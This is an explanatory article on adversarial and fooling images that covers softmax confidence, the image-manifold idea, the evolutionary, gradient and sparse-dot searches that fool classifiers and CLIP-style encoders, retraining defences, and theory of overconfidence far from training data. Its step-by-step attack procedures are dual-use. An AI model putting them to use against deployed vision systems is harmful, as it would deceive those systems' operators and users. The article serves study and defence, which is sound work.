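# Adversarial and off-manifold images: why image classifiers and people disagree about the same picture

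## What do a classifier and a person each do with an image?

An image classifier is a neural network that takes a picture and returns a probability for each label on a fixed list. The best-known list comes from ImageNet, a collection of more than a million photographs in 1,000 categories that researchers have used for over a decade to train and compare classifiers. On ordinary photographs, a good classifier and a person mostly agree. In 2013, two research groups independently found an effective way to search for pictures on which they disagree, according to a guide to attacks on machine learning from NIST (2025), the US standards agency. A change too faint for people to see could switch a network's label from "lion" to "library". *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled* (Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune, 2014) showed the reverse, with pictures that look like television static to people but that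 a network labelled as familiar objects with near certainty.

### A picture as a point

A digital photograph is a list of numbers. ImageNet classifiers commonly take pictures of 224 by 224 pixels, and each pixel has one number each for red, green and blue, so the list has 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 entries. A picture made of two grey pixels would need only two numbers, so it could be plotted as a point in a square, with all-black in one corner and all-white in the opposite one. A picture made of three grey pixels would be a point in a cube. Nobody can draw a space with 150,528 axes, but every possible picture is still one point in it, and image space is the set of all these points. If each number can take 256 values, image space holds 256^150,528 pictures, a figure more than 362,000 digits long, and nearly all of them look like static.

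Altering a picture moves the point that represents it. The length of that move, given by one of several Lp distances, measures how much the pixels changed, not how much the picture seems to have changed.

### From scores to confidence

The classifier turns the 150,528 numbers into one raw score per label, the logit. A logit can be any number, positive or negative. The softmax formula then converts the logits z into probabilities by raising e to the power of each one and dividing by the total:

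p(label i) = e^(z_i) / (e^(z_1) + e^(z_2) + … + e^(z_K))

A classifier with only three labels, cat, dog and lion, might produce the logits 4, 2 and 1 for a photograph of a cat. Their exponentials are about 54.6, 7.4 and 2.7, which add up to 64.7. Dividing each exponential by this sum gives probabilities of about 84 per cent for cat, 11 for dog and 4 for lion. The probability of a label is the classifier's confidence in that label.

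The probabilities depend only on the gaps between the logits. Subtracting 10 from all three gives −6, −8 and −9 but leaves the probabilities unchanged. A picture that scores badly on every label, but slightly less badly on cat, can therefore still get a probability of 84 per cent for cat. Because the probabilities always add up to one, the nearest the formula can get to "there is nothing here" is an even split, with a third for each label (or 0.1 per cent each with 1,000 labels). Nothing in the arithmetic makes static produce an even split. An engineer can add a rule that lets the system decline to answer, an option that Goodfellow (2018) mentions in *Defense Against the Dark Arts* for designers who expect an attack. However, a rule based on low confidence helps only where confidence does drop on strange pictures.

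A classifier's confidence also does not have to match how often it is right. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, put the typical confidence of standard networks at 95 per cent or more. Networks hardened against small alterations have a confidence of only 60 to 70 per cent on small test photographs that they label correctly. Both kinds of network can therefore be right about the same picture with very different confidence.

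A person looking at the picture doesn't have to choose one of the classifier's labels. They can answer "nothing", or "a cat, badly printed", or "some kind of fruit". Formal treatments allow for this. Petersen and Zech (2024), in *Mathematical theory of deep learning*, give their classifier two possible outputs, panda and wombat, and give the function that represents human judgement a third for irrelevant or nonsensical input. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, call their extra output the "garbage class". If people put a picture in that class, any label the classifier returns will differ from theirs. The classifier has to return some label for the static, so only its 99 per cent confidence needs explaining.

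### Where photographs lie

Some small changes to a photograph of a cat produce another believable photograph. The background could be a different colour, the light dimmer, or the cat a little further to the left. But changing the pixels at random just makes the image look noisy. *Computing Diffusion Geometry* (2026) uses this contrast to explain that natural images are low-dimensional because only a few directions in image space lead from any one of them to others. Researchers therefore commonly assume that photographs of real scenes fill a thin region of image space, the natural-image manifold, and call anything outside it off-manifold.

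The intrinsic dimension of a set of pictures is the number of variables needed to specify a picture's place in the set. For example, an old test collection has 698 greyscale pictures of a sculpted face. Each picture is 64 by 64 pixels, so it is a point in a space of 4,096 dimensions. But the pictures differ only because the camera moves in two ways and the light in one, so the intrinsic dimension should be three.

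People can still recognise some off-manifold images. If faint static is added to the cat photograph, the result is strictly off the manifold, because no camera pointed at a real cat would have recorded that exact pattern, but people still see a cat. Petersen and Zech compare a picture of pure noise with a panda that has a trace of noise added. Both lie outside the set of real photographs, but their human judge labels the first "nonrelevant" and the second "panda". A real photograph can also be hard to recognise. Goodfellow took an ordinary phone picture of an apple in a mesh bag, and his family could tell that it was fruit but were not sure it was an apple.

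"Manifold" is also used more loosely here than in mathematics, where it means a space that looks like flat space of one fixed dimension around every point. Real photographs lie near such a surface rather than exactly on it. *Polynomial Denoisers on the Image Manifold* (2026) acknowledges this but assumes for its proofs that they lie exactly on it. There may also be several separate surfaces. *Verifying the Union of Manifolds Hypothesis for Image Data* (Brown et al., 2022) estimated the intrinsic dimension of each category in six standard image collections. The estimates differed between categories, which fits several surfaces better than one.

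In *The Intrinsic Dimension of Images and Its Impact on Learning*, Pope, Zhu and colleagues (2021) measured how thin the region is by estimating its dimension, d, from the distances between neighbouring pictures. If points are spread along a line, doubling the radius around one of them doubles the number of neighbours inside. On a sheet the number quadruples, and in d dimensions it grows by a factor of 2^d, so d can be calculated from the distances. For ImageNet they got between 26 and 43, depending on how many neighbours they counted, compared with 150,528 numbers per picture. They also checked the method on pictures from an image generator restricted to ten free inputs, and the estimates settled around ten.

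I would not lean on the exact figures.

Estimates of this type come out too low when a collection has too few pictures for its dimension, and *Intrinsic Dimension Estimation for Radio Galaxy Zoo using Diffusion Models* (2025) reports that later work found the underestimate to be severe. For handwritten digits, where Pope and colleagues had found 7 to 13 dimensions, a newer method gives 66 for the digit 1 and 152 for the digit 9. The pictures have 784 pixels, so 152 is about a fifth of the maximum. Estimates vary even for the sculpted face, which changes in only three ways. *A Survey and Comparative Evaluation of Intrinsic Dimension Estimators* (2025) tested eight methods on it and got answers from 3.5 to 25.7. Photographs do seem to occupy far fewer dimensions than they have pixels, but the estimate of how many fewer depends heavily on the method.

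### Three ways to disagree

A classifier's label for a picture can change even when the picture looks the same to people. Wichmann and Geirhos (2023), in *Are Deep Neural Networks Adequate Behavioural Models of Human Visual Perception?*, show a photograph of bananas that a standard network labels as a baseball, a power drill or an African crocodile, depending on which faint pattern they add. No colour value changes by more than 1 per cent of its range, and people see bananas in every version. The term "adversarial example" usually means an image like these, which someone has altered on purpose so that a classifier mislabels it, typically with a change people barely notice.

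A classifier can also attach a confident label to a picture in which people recognise no object. Nguyen and colleagues called these fooling images, and they need not be based on a photograph. Salvatore and colleagues tried to estimate how much of the space of possible images such pictures occupy. They repeatedly started from random noise and adjusted it until a network gave a chosen label more than 90 per cent confidence. For a standard ImageNet network, the resulting images spread over more than 130,000 of the 150,528 dimensions, while real photographs of a category spread over roughly 20. The comparison is a little lopsided because it represents human judgement with photographs alone, and people would also accept as cats many pictures that no camera took, including the one with faint static. Still, most of the images generated for the network look like noise, and people would not call those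 cats.

In the remaining case, the image changes enough that people see something different, but the classifier's label stays the same. Tramèr and colleagues turned a handwritten 3 into a 5 by altering 20 pixels, and classifiers that were not sensitive enough to such changes still labelled it 3. Borji (2022), in *A New Kind of Adversarial Example*, made the alteration so large that a person would probably answer wrongly or decline to answer, while the classifier kept its original label. Borji regards the results as closely related to fooling images. If a picture of a cat is altered until people can't recognize anything in it, and the classifier still confidently labels it "cat", the result is much like a fooling image.

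### Which answer is correct

Calling any of these a mistake requires a right answer to compare it with. Some tasks have one regardless of what people think, such as deciding whether a number is prime. A photograph of a cat also has a right answer, because there was a cat in front of the camera. But once someone has altered the pixels, the picture no longer records any real scene, and it becomes unclear what it is "really" a picture of.

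In *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018) define the correct label for an altered picture as the one people gave the clean original. They assume the alteration is too small to change the true category, but they do not require it to be invisible.

To test whether altered pictures can mislead people as well as classifiers, an experimenter has to judge answers against the clean picture and allow alterations that people can perceive. If the correct answer were whatever people said about the altered picture, people could never be wrong about it. If alterations had to be invisible, none could count as misleading a person, because an alteration that changes a person's answer has changed what that person perceives. With the clean picture as the standard, when a viewer calls an altered cat a dog, the experimenter can count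 that as an error.

There are also practical reasons. Goodfellow points out that asking people to label every altered picture is slow and expensive, whereas reusing the clean original's label is free. Real attackers also often don't need to hide their changes. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of someone illegally streaming a pay-per-view boxing match, who crops or re-films the picture to get past an automatic copyright filter. The viewers can see the change but don't care.

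The convention of giving an altered picture the label of its clean original fails when the alteration is big enough to change what the picture shows. Tramèr and colleagues altered digits by hand, changing no pixel by more than 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1, and their human judges gave 88 per cent of the results a new label. A classifier that kept the old label would be scored as correct on those pictures, even though nearly everyone looking at them would disagree. The convention also can't be applied to a fooling image that began as noise, because it has no clean original. The only available standard there is people's judgement of the picture itself, and they see no object in it.

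Definitions of "adversarial example" differ on whether fooling images count. Goodfellow, who coined the term, now prefers a broad definition that includes them. It covers any input "intentionally designed to cause the model to make a mistake", even if the input fails to do so or wasn't made from a clean picture. The formal definition in Petersen and Zech excludes fooling images because it requires the altered picture to lie within a set distance of an original that the classifier gets right, and people must put both pictures in the same meaningful category.

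Wichmann and Geirhos use an even stricter definition of adversarial examples for human vision. A tiny change must be able to make people assign any picture to any other category, as it does for the network with the bananas. They think it exceedingly unlikely that people have adversarial examples in this sense, and they object to using the term for pictures that only shift people's answers under difficult viewing conditions. Part of the argument over whether people can be fooled is therefore about what the term means. Wichmann and Geirhos would change their minds if people who saw the altered bananas for at least 100 to 200 milliseconds, and had to choose between "banana" and "crocodile", chose "crocodile".

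## How are noise-like images made that a network labels with confidence?

To make a fooling image, a researcher picks a label, starts from a picture that shows nothing, and changes it slightly. The researcher keeps the change if it raises the network's confidence in the label and discards it if not, then tries another. After enough rounds, the confidence can pass 99 per cent.

Nguyen and colleagues tried this on two networks. LeNet classifies handwritten digits from the standard MNIST dataset and gets fewer than 1 per cent of them wrong. AlexNet sorts photographs into the 1,000 ImageNet categories. It was well known at the time but much weaker than later networks, and its top label was wrong for 42.6 per cent of test photographs.

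### Breeding pictures

Their main tool was an evolutionary algorithm, a search that copies good candidates with random changes and keeps the copies that do better. They used one called MAP-Elites, which keeps many winners instead of one. Mouret and Clune (2015), in *Illuminating search spaces by mapping elites*, explain it with robots: an engineer sorts designs by height and weight, and the algorithm looks for the fastest robot of each height and weight. For fooling images, the network's labels take the place of heights and weights, and confidence takes the place of speed. The search runs like this:

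1. Generate random pictures and show them to the network.
2. For each label, store the picture that gets the highest confidence. This picture is the label's champion.
3. Pick a champion at random and make a copy with random changes.
4. Show the copy to the network and read off the confidence for every label.
5. Wherever the copy beats the current champion, put the copy in its place. Then go back to step 3.

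The search needs only the network's output, so it also works on a network whose inner workings are secret. A changed copy of the best "starfish" picture so far might be the best "lemon" so far, so progress on one label can help with another. Mouret and Clune call this goal switching. It saved computing time in the fooling experiments, but Nguyen and colleagues got the same results when they bred pictures for one label at a time.

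### Static and patterns

The appearance of the finished pictures depends on how the algorithm stores them. The direct encoding stores every pixel value separately. A picture for AlexNet had 256 × 256 pixels with three numbers each (for hue, saturation and brightness), all random at the start. Each number had a 10 per cent chance of changing in a copy, and this chance halved every 1,000 generations. Neighbouring pixels change independently, so the results look like static.

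An image can also be stored as a formula that draws it. A compositional pattern-producing network, or CPPN, takes the position (x, y) of a pixel and returns its colour. It combines simple functions such as sine waves and bell curves. If x goes through a bell curve centred on the middle of the picture, the left and right halves mirror each other, because the curve has the same height on both sides. If y goes through a sine wave, the pattern repeats from top to bottom. A single mutation to the formula can change the whole picture. The formulas start simple and gain parts over time.

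CPPNs can draw recognisable things. Visitors to the website PicBreeder choose which pictures become the parents of the next generation, and they have bred pictures that both people and AlexNet recognise. Nguyen and colleagues had hoped their search would produce recognisable pictures too.

For each digit, every run took under 50 generations to produce static that LeNet labelled as that digit with at least 99.99 per cent confidence. Patterned pictures reached the same confidence after a few generations.

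AlexNet was harder to fool. After 5,000 generations of patterned pictures, the median confidence across the 1,000 labels was 88.11 per cent, about the same as its median of 86.7 per cent on real photographs that it labels correctly. For static, the median was only 21.59 per cent after 20,000 generations, although 45 labels had reached 99 per cent or more.

The first experiment found low confidence for static because its search stopped early. Gupta, Adami and Dolson (2025), in *SPOOF*, repeated the experiment on AlexNet with the original settings, which allowed about 8,000 pictures per label, and got a similar median confidence of 25.89 per cent. When they allowed 50,000, the median rose to 99.91 per cent, so AlexNet had no special protection against static.

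In the original experiment, dogs and cats were the hardest classes to produce confidently labelled images for. Nguyen and colleagues give two possible reasons. ImageNet has many photographs of dogs and cats, so the network may have learned to recognise them better. The softmax formula may also limit the confidence of any one breed. ImageNet has many separate labels for dog breeds, and a pattern that raises the logit for one breed tends to raise the others. If ten breeds have the same high logit, none of them can get more than 10 per cent. A patterned picture might therefore get low confidence for "Japanese spaniel" even though the network's total for all dog breeds is high, so a low score for one breed doesn't necessarily mean that the network classified the picture sensibly.

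### What the patterns contain

Many of the patterned pictures share some features with the object their label names. The one for "starfish" has the blue of water and the orange of a starfish, "baseball" has red stitching on white, and "remote control" has a grid of buttons. Nguyen and colleagues argue that the search only has to produce features that distinguish a label from the others, not every feature of a real example. Their explanation for the high confidence starts from this point and contrasts networks that only separate labels with models of which pictures are likely.

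The same feature often appears many times in one picture. This could just be because CPPNs tend to produce repeating patterns. To check, Nguyen and colleagues removed some of the copies by hand and showed the pictures to AlexNet again. In many cases its confidence fell slightly, so the extra copies had been raising it. A network that had learned the overall structure of a remote control should instead be less confident when the picture has far more buttons than a real remote. Nguyen and colleagues conclude that networks tend to learn small and medium-sized features rather than the overall structure of an object.

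I find this suggestive but not conclusive, because the drops were small and the test covered hand-picked details of pictures that the search had already pushed to high confidence.

Different runs of the search found different pictures for the same label, so there are evidently many ways to fool AlexNet into giving each label. Within one run, related labels often shared a design. For instance, one type of picture scored highly for three kinds of lizard.

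### Following the gradient

Someone who has the network's weights can calculate the gradient instead of guessing which changes will help. The gradient shows how a small change in each pixel value would affect the confidence, for all pixels at once. Gradient ascent nudges every pixel in the direction that raises the confidence, recalculates the gradient, and repeats.

Nguyen and colleagues started from the average of all ImageNet photographs, which is nearly blank, and added random noise with a standard deviation of 1/255 of the pixel range, or about one brightness step. They then adjusted the image along the gradient until AlexNet's confidence reached 99.99 per cent. The results were mostly unrecognisable and looked different from both the bred static and the bred patterns. Different starting noise led to different final pictures.

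Parts of objects became recognisable when a penalty pulled the pixel values slightly back towards the average photograph at each step. Some versions also blurred the picture a little. Average confidence dropped to 98.6 per cent in the version without blurring, and with the strongest blurring many labels never reached 99 per cent. At least for this network, making a picture look more like the object could lower its confidence in the label.

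### A few dots on a plain canvas

If a fooling image for "baseball" contains red stitching, the network is partly responding to a real feature of baseballs. In *Are DNNs fooled by extremely unrecognizable images?*, Kumano, Kera and Yamasaki (2020) asked whether images without any such features could also fool a network. They made what they called sparse fooling images by changing only a few pixels in a single-colour image.

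For a very simple classifier, the mathematics shows why a few pixels can be enough. Suppose there are only two labels, and each logit is a weighted sum of the pixel values. Let δ_i be the weight of pixel i for the first label minus its weight for the second. The confidence p in the first label then satisfies

ln(p / (1 − p)) = δ_1 x_1 + δ_2 x_2 + … + δ_D x_D

where x_i is the brightness of pixel i, from 0 to 255. A confidence of 90 per cent requires the right-hand side to reach ln 9, or about 2.2. On a black canvas every x_i is zero, so the attacker turns the pixels with the largest positive δ up to 255. If five pixels each have a δ of only 0.002, they contribute 5 × 255 × 0.002 = 2.55, which gives a confidence of about 93 per cent. The other pixels contribute nothing, because they are black. Kumano and colleagues proved related conditions for a network with one hidden layer and for another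 type of non-linear classifier.

They then tested deep networks trained on CIFAR-10, a set of 32-by-32-pixel photographs in ten categories. They used an evolutionary search to look for the best positions and colours for the dots. With five dots on a black canvas, the network VGG16 gave an average confidence of 99 per cent for each of the ten labels. Networks also labelled some canvases confidently without any dots. For example, a ResNet-50 network labelled a plain green square "plane" with 99 per cent confidence.

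Other combinations failed. VGG16's confidence in "car" stayed at zero on a blue canvas, for example, even with 125 dots. The search method seems at least partly responsible, because a gradient-based method did find blue "car" images, though it could alter more pixels.

On ImageNet, almost all attempts with five changed pixels failed. Five pixels make up about 0.5 per cent of a CIFAR-10 picture but 0.01 per cent of an ImageNet one. A longer search did find a grey picture with ten changed pixels, which a ResNet-50 labelled "centipede" with 91 per cent confidence.

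Gupta and colleagues got much further in 2025 by allowing more dots and using a simpler search, called SPOOF. It starts with a black canvas and changes one randomly chosen colour value of one pixel to a new random value. If the network's confidence in the chosen label goes up, SPOOF keeps the change. It makes 50,000 tries per label on a single picture, with no population or breeding. They tested it on AlexNet and two newer networks, ResNet-50 and ViT-B/16. Like AlexNet, ResNet-50 is a convolutional network, which slides small filters across the picture. ViT-B/16 is a transformer, which cuts the picture into patches of 16 by 16 pixels and combines information from all of them.

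On ResNet-50, the median confidence across the 1,000 labels was 98.02 per cent after SPOOF had changed 1.25 per cent of the pixel values. The median was 99.61 per cent on ViT-B/16 with 3.62 per cent changed, and 96.85 per cent on AlexNet with 2.35 per cent changed. The averages were lower for the two convolutional networks, at about 80 per cent for ResNet-50 and 75 per cent for AlexNet, so high confidence remained hard to achieve for a minority of labels. ViT-B/16 had no such group of labels, and its average was 99.41 per cent.

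ViT-B/16 was the easiest to fool overall. With the original search for static, its median was 95.08 per cent, compared with 28.67 for ResNet-50 and 25.89 for AlexNet. The exception was patterned pictures, where AlexNet reached 90.81 per cent, compared with 79.48 for ViT-B/16 and 51.62 for ResNet-50. The comparison covers only three networks, which also differ in size and training, so it can't show that transformers in general are easier to fool.

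Kumano and colleagues attributed sparse fooling images to max pooling, a step that keeps the strongest response in each small area and discards its exact position. In their tests on digits, a network with max pooling was easier to fool than the same network without it. But max pooling can't be necessary, because sparse images also fool ViT-B/16, which doesn't use it. They also tested a design called CapsNet, which never gave sparse images more than about 21 per cent confidence on digits. That is weak evidence that CapsNet resists such images, since it gave real digits only 20 per cent.

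The claim that people can't recognise these pictures is based on the researchers' own judgement. Neither Nguyen and colleagues nor Gupta and colleagues report showing the pictures to test subjects, although other researchers later ran such tests. Few readers will doubt the claim for scattered dots on black. It is less certain for the patterned pictures, some of which Nguyen and colleagues found recognisable once they knew the label, including a bagel, a strawberry and a chain-link fence.

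### Do the images fool other networks?

Nguyen and colleagues tested whether networks share weaknesses by showing patterned pictures made for one network to another. They first used two copies of AlexNet that differed only in their random starting weights. The second copy gave the same top label as the first for about 64 per cent of the pictures, but both copies reached 99 per cent confidence on only 6 per cent. For two copies of LeNet, the figures were 46 and 27 per cent.

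The overlap was smaller between networks of different design. AlexNet and GoogLeNet, both ImageNet classifiers, gave the same label to 20.7 per cent of the pictures made for GoogLeNet and 17.3 per cent of those made for AlexNet. With 1,000 possible labels, chance agreement would be around 0.1 per cent. The networks must have learned some of the same features from the same photographs.

Using several networks together didn't prevent fooling either. Nguyen and colleagues evolved pictures to raise the average confidence of three networks. After 4,000 generations, they had pictures with an average confidence of at least 90 per cent for 231 of the 1,000 labels.

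Five-dot images made to fool one network can also fool another. On CIFAR-10, Kumano and colleagues found that 45 per cent of the images made for ResNet-50 also got at least 90 per cent confidence for their label from VGG16, but only 9 per cent of those made for VGG16 did so from ResNet-50. They suggest that images made for a network that is harder to fool work better on one that is easier to fool.

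### Teaching a network to reject them

A natural remedy is to train the network to recognize such pictures under an extra label, "fooling image". Nguyen and colleagues tried this on digits, adding 6,000 patterned pictures to the training set under an eleventh label. They trained a new LeNet on this set and evolved new pictures to fool it. Then they added 1,000 of the new pictures to the training set and repeated the process.

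The fifteenth network in this series was as accurate on real digits as the first, and fooling images made up about a quarter of its training set. The search still produced images that the network labelled with a median confidence of 99.15 per cent. The median fell to 73 per cent for the fourth network and 76 per cent for the seventh, but recovered in the next round both times.

Nguyen and colleagues trained a new AlexNet on ImageNet plus 9,000 fooling images under a 1,001st label, about seven times as many images as an ordinary label has. After this one round, the median confidence that the search could reach fell from 88.1 to 11.7 per cent. The new network was no less accurate on real photographs.

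When Nguyen and colleagues showed the network 70 recognisable pictures from PicBreeder, it labelled 45 of them as fooling images. It had apparently learned to spot the style of CPPN pictures, whether or not they showed anything. The researchers think this is also why the remedy worked better on photographs than on digits, since CPPN pictures are easier to tell apart from photographs than from pen strokes.

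Kumano and colleagues retrained VGG16 four times on images with dots on a black canvas. The final network rejected every held-out image of this kind, and the success rate of new attacks with black canvases fell from 99 to 19 per cent. When they switched to a white canvas, 99 per cent of the attacks succeeded.

Gupta and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2025 and got mixed results. For each network and type of attack, they added a fooling label, retrained the network on 10,000 fooling images, and attacked it again. The table gives the median confidence, in per cent, before and after retraining.

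| Network | Patterned pictures | Static | SPOOF |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 90.81 → 83.97 | 99.91 → 99.72 | 96.85 → 97.24 |
| ResNet-50 | 51.62 → 60.05 | 79.51 → 2.60 | 98.02 → 99.72 |
| ViT-B/16 | 79.48 → 75.42 | 99.49 → 99.95 | 99.61 → 99.99 |

Retraining clearly worked only for static on ResNet-50. For patterned pictures on AlexNet, the drop was far smaller than the one Nguyen and colleagues had seen. However, Gupta and colleagues retrained only the last layer of each network, whereas Nguyen and colleagues trained a whole new network. Gupta and colleagues also allowed SPOOF 150,000 tries per label after retraining instead of 50,000, so its before and after figures aren't directly comparable. Their conclusion that retraining offers "no meaningful resilience" is fair for last-layer retraining, but they didn't test full retraining.

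Making a network robust to small alterations does not seem to remove the problem either. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (Reznik, Sipper and colleagues, 2026) describes earlier work in which researchers searched for pictures on which two robust networks disagreed. The resulting pictures were often unrecognisable.

### Networks without a fixed list of labels

Many newer systems use an image encoder instead of choosing a label from a fixed list. The encoder turns a picture into a long list of numbers, called an embedding, and a program compares embeddings to find similar pictures or matching captions. CLIP, a widely used type, is trained to give a picture and its caption similar embeddings. In *Fooling Contrastive Language-Image Pre-trained Models with CLIPMasterPrints*, Freiberger, Kun and colleagues (2023) made images that each match many different captions,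 though people see nothing in the images related to those captions.

*SPOOK* (Gupta, Pandya and colleagues, 2026) applied the random-dot search to two such encoders: OpenCLIP, an open version of CLIP, and DINOv3, which learns from pictures alone. This time the search started from a white canvas and kept each change that brought the picture's embedding closer to a chosen target, such as the caption "a photo of an Irish water spaniel". An attack succeeded if the picture matched its target better than any of 999 other targets.

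With OpenCLIP, 94.1 per cent of the attacks succeeded after changing an average of 0.29 per cent of the pixel values, or about 440 numbers. The pictures had an average similarity of 0.33 to their captions, compared with 0.27 for real photographs. For DINOv3 the success rate was 85.8 per cent. These scores are similarities, not probabilities, so they don't show high confidence in the strict sense, but a search engine that ranks pictures by similarity would still put the dot pictures first.

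In a control experiment, pictures with the same number of randomly chosen dots came first only 0.1 per cent of the time, the rate expected by chance, so the choice of dots mattered. The search almost never succeeded when it started from dense random noise instead of a white canvas.

The pictures were also fragile. Ordinary JPEG compression cut the success rate on OpenCLIP from 94 to 14 per cent in a sample of 64 targets, and cropping away a narrow border cut it to 5 per cent. Images made for one version of OpenCLIP worked on another only about 1 per cent of the time, a much lower transfer rate than Nguyen and colleagues had found for patterned pictures. An attacker would need access to the exact encoder and a way to deliver the file unchanged.

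Vision-language models, which answer questions about pictures in ordinary sentences, have a related problem that arises without any search for a fooling image. Asadi and colleagues (2026) found in *Mirage* that leading models readily describe pictures they were never given, including signs of disease in missing medical scans. As with fooling images, nothing visible supports the models' detailed answers, but here there is no image at all.

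Unlike a classifier with a fixed list of labels, such a model can say that it doesn't know, but it often gives another answer. In *Seeing without Looking* (2026), seven models answered multiple-choice questions that included "unknown" as an option. When the picture was missing, six of the seven never chose "unknown". When the picture was very noisy, Gemma-12B chose it 78 per cent of the time and Qwen3-32B 81 per cent, while the other five ranged from 0 to 16 per cent.

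*Detect Before You Leap* (2026) proposes a separate check that runs before the model's answer reaches the user. Part of this check uses simple pixel statistics to catch blank and noisy pictures. Kumano and colleagues had noted that a simple filter could remove their sparse images, but doubted that anyone could write filters for every kind of picture far from real photographs.

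## Why does confidence stay high far from the training images?

Nguyen and colleagues attribute fooling images to the classifier being a discriminative model, which learns p(label | image), the probability of each label for a given picture. Training only requires it to separate photographs with different labels. The boundaries between labels extend beyond the photographs through all of image space, so every possible picture falls into some label's region. Photographs of starfish occupy a tiny part of the "starfish" region, so a search can end up deep inside that region, far from any boundary or photograph.

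A generative model instead learns which pictures are likely, and many such models can estimate p(image). Nguyen and colleagues suggested that a system could discount a confident label if the picture was improbable. They couldn't test this in 2014 because generative models did not yet work well on pictures as large and varied as those in ImageNet.

In many networks, the logits keep growing outside the region where photographs lie, which keeps confidence high. The large region of image space assigned to each label wouldn't by itself make confidence high, because the logits could level off far from the photographs.

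### Plain noise

In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014), Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy used the term "rubbish class" for inputs that people would put in none of the categories. They drew such inputs at random rather than searching for them. Each of their 10,000 samples had 784 values drawn from a bell curve, one for each pixel of an MNIST digit. They counted an error whenever a classifier gave any class more than 50 per cent confidence. A maxout network, whose units each output the largest of several weighted sums, made errors on 98.35 per cent of the samples, with an average confidence of 92.8 per cent on those errors. A similar network for CIFAR-10 photographs made errors on 93.4 per cent of 1,000 noise samples, with an average confidence of 84.4 per cent.

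Softmax regression has no hidden layers. It computes one weighted sum of the pixels per label and applies the softmax formula. Its error rate on noise was 59.8 per cent, with 70.8 per cent confidence. Goodfellow and colleagues don't name the dataset for these two figures, but both appear to come from the same digit experiment. A classifier can therefore make confident mistakes on noise without being deep, though the deeper network made more of them.

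Most of these samples could not be stored as image files. Their pixel values came from a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, so about two-thirds of them would fall outside the 0-to-1 range that the paper uses elsewhere for digit pixels.

With random noise, an attacker also can't choose the label. On digits, 45.3 per cent of the maxout network's errors were 5s and none were 8s. On CIFAR-10, about half were frogs, and none were airplanes, cars, horses, ships or trucks. To get a particular label, Goodfellow and colleagues moved each noise sample one step along the gradient for that label. This worked 75.3 per cent of the time on average, ranging from 24.7 per cent for airplanes to 100 per cent for frogs and trucks. They concluded that the evolutionary search used by Nguyen and colleagues was unnecessary, except perhaps on ImageNet. The exception matters because static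 needed tens of thousands of tries per label to fool AlexNet.

One explanation for the high confidence is linearity. A weighted sum of the pixels keeps growing as the pixel values grow, so a linear model gives its most extreme outputs far from the training data.

### Confidence along a ray

*Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) turned this idea into a theorem about a large family of deep networks. A ReLU is a unit that passes on positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. A network made of weighted sums and ReLUs is piecewise linear, which means that it divides the input space into a finite number of flat-sided regions, and inside each region every logit is a weighted sum of the pixel values plus a constant, the bias.

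According to the theorem, if someone takes almost any input x and multiplies all its values by a growing factor α, the confidence in one of the labels tends to 100 per cent. The proof has four steps:

1. As α grows, the input αx moves outwards from zero along a straight ray.
2. The regions are convex, so a ray that leaves one can never re-enter it. There are finitely many regions, so the ray must eventually stay in one of them for good.
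3. In that last region, the logit of label k is α(v_k · x) + a_k, where v_k holds the label's weights and a_k is its bias.
4. Unless there is an exact tie, one label has the largest v_k · x. Its lead over every other label grows in proportion to α while the biases stay fixed, and the softmax formula turns a growing lead into a probability that approaches one.

The proof assumes that no two labels have identical weights in a region, which is hardly a restriction for a normally trained network.

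For example, suppose there are two labels, both biases are zero, and the logits for some input differ by 0.5. The confidence is e^0.5 / (1 + e^0.5), or 62 per cent. Multiplying the input by 10 keeps its pattern the same but widens the gap to 5 and raises the confidence to 99.3 per cent. Multiplying the original input by 20 gives a gap of 10 and a confidence of 99.995 per cent.

A common way to make a network less confident is to divide all its logits by a fixed number before applying softmax. Dividing by 10 would reduce the last gap from 10 to 1 and the confidence to 73 per cent. But multiplying the input by 200 instead of 20 would restore the gap of 10, so the same high confidence would return farther from the training images.

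Some classifiers do become unsure far from their training data. A radial basis function (RBF) network compares the input with stored examples. Each example contributes to the logits in proportion to e^(−γr²), where r is its distance from the input and γ sets how quickly its influence fades. Far from all the examples, every logit is close to zero, and softmax gives an even split. Hein and colleagues calculated how far is far enough. Each of K labels gets a probability within ε of 1/K once the distance r to the nearest training example satisfies

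r² ≥ (1/γ) × ln(A / ln(1 + Kε))

where A measures how differently the stored examples count towards different labels. With ten labels, γ = 1, A = 100 and ε = 0.01, a distance of 2.64 is enough to keep every label between 9 and 11 per cent.

An RBF network made no errors in the noise test by Goodfellow and colleagues, but its average confidence on ordinary test digits was only 60.6 per cent. RBF units respond only near particular points, so they are poor at recognising a familiar object that has been shifted or otherwise transformed. Goodfellow and colleagues also tried to build deep RBF networks but couldn't get the training error down.

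### Networks that escape the theorem

The theorem doesn't cover every modern network. Rashid, Hacker and colleagues (2024), in *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks*, point out that layer normalisation prevents the unlimited growth. It rescales the numbers inside the network to a standard mean and spread, separately for each input, so the logits that come after it have an upper limit. *Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation* (2025) argues that one such step is enough. The older batch normalisation uses averages from the training pictures and doesn't limit the logits in this way.

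Limiting the logits doesn't prevent fooling images, though. The transformer ViT-B/16 uses layer normalisation, which limits its logits, yet the random-dot search SPOOF fooled it easily. With 1,000 labels, a logit 12 higher than each of the others is enough for 99.4 per cent confidence. The unlimited logit growth described by the theorem is therefore one cause of high confidence, but fooling images can occur without it.

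For networks without layer normalisation, Rashid and colleagues propose an extra label whose logit grows faster than the rest. An ordinary logit is a weighted sum of the features the network computes from the picture. The extra logit is a weighted sum of the squares of those features, with only positive weights. Suppose the network computes a single feature g, an ordinary label has the logit 5g, and the extra label has the logit 0.1g². At g = 10 the ordinary logit is 50 and the extra logit is 10, but at g = 100 they are 500 and 1,000. For ReLU networks, they proved that the extra label has the largest logit on almost every ray once the input is far enough away. For pictures closer to the training data, the method relies on examples of unfamiliar images during training.

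### Back inside the range of real pixels

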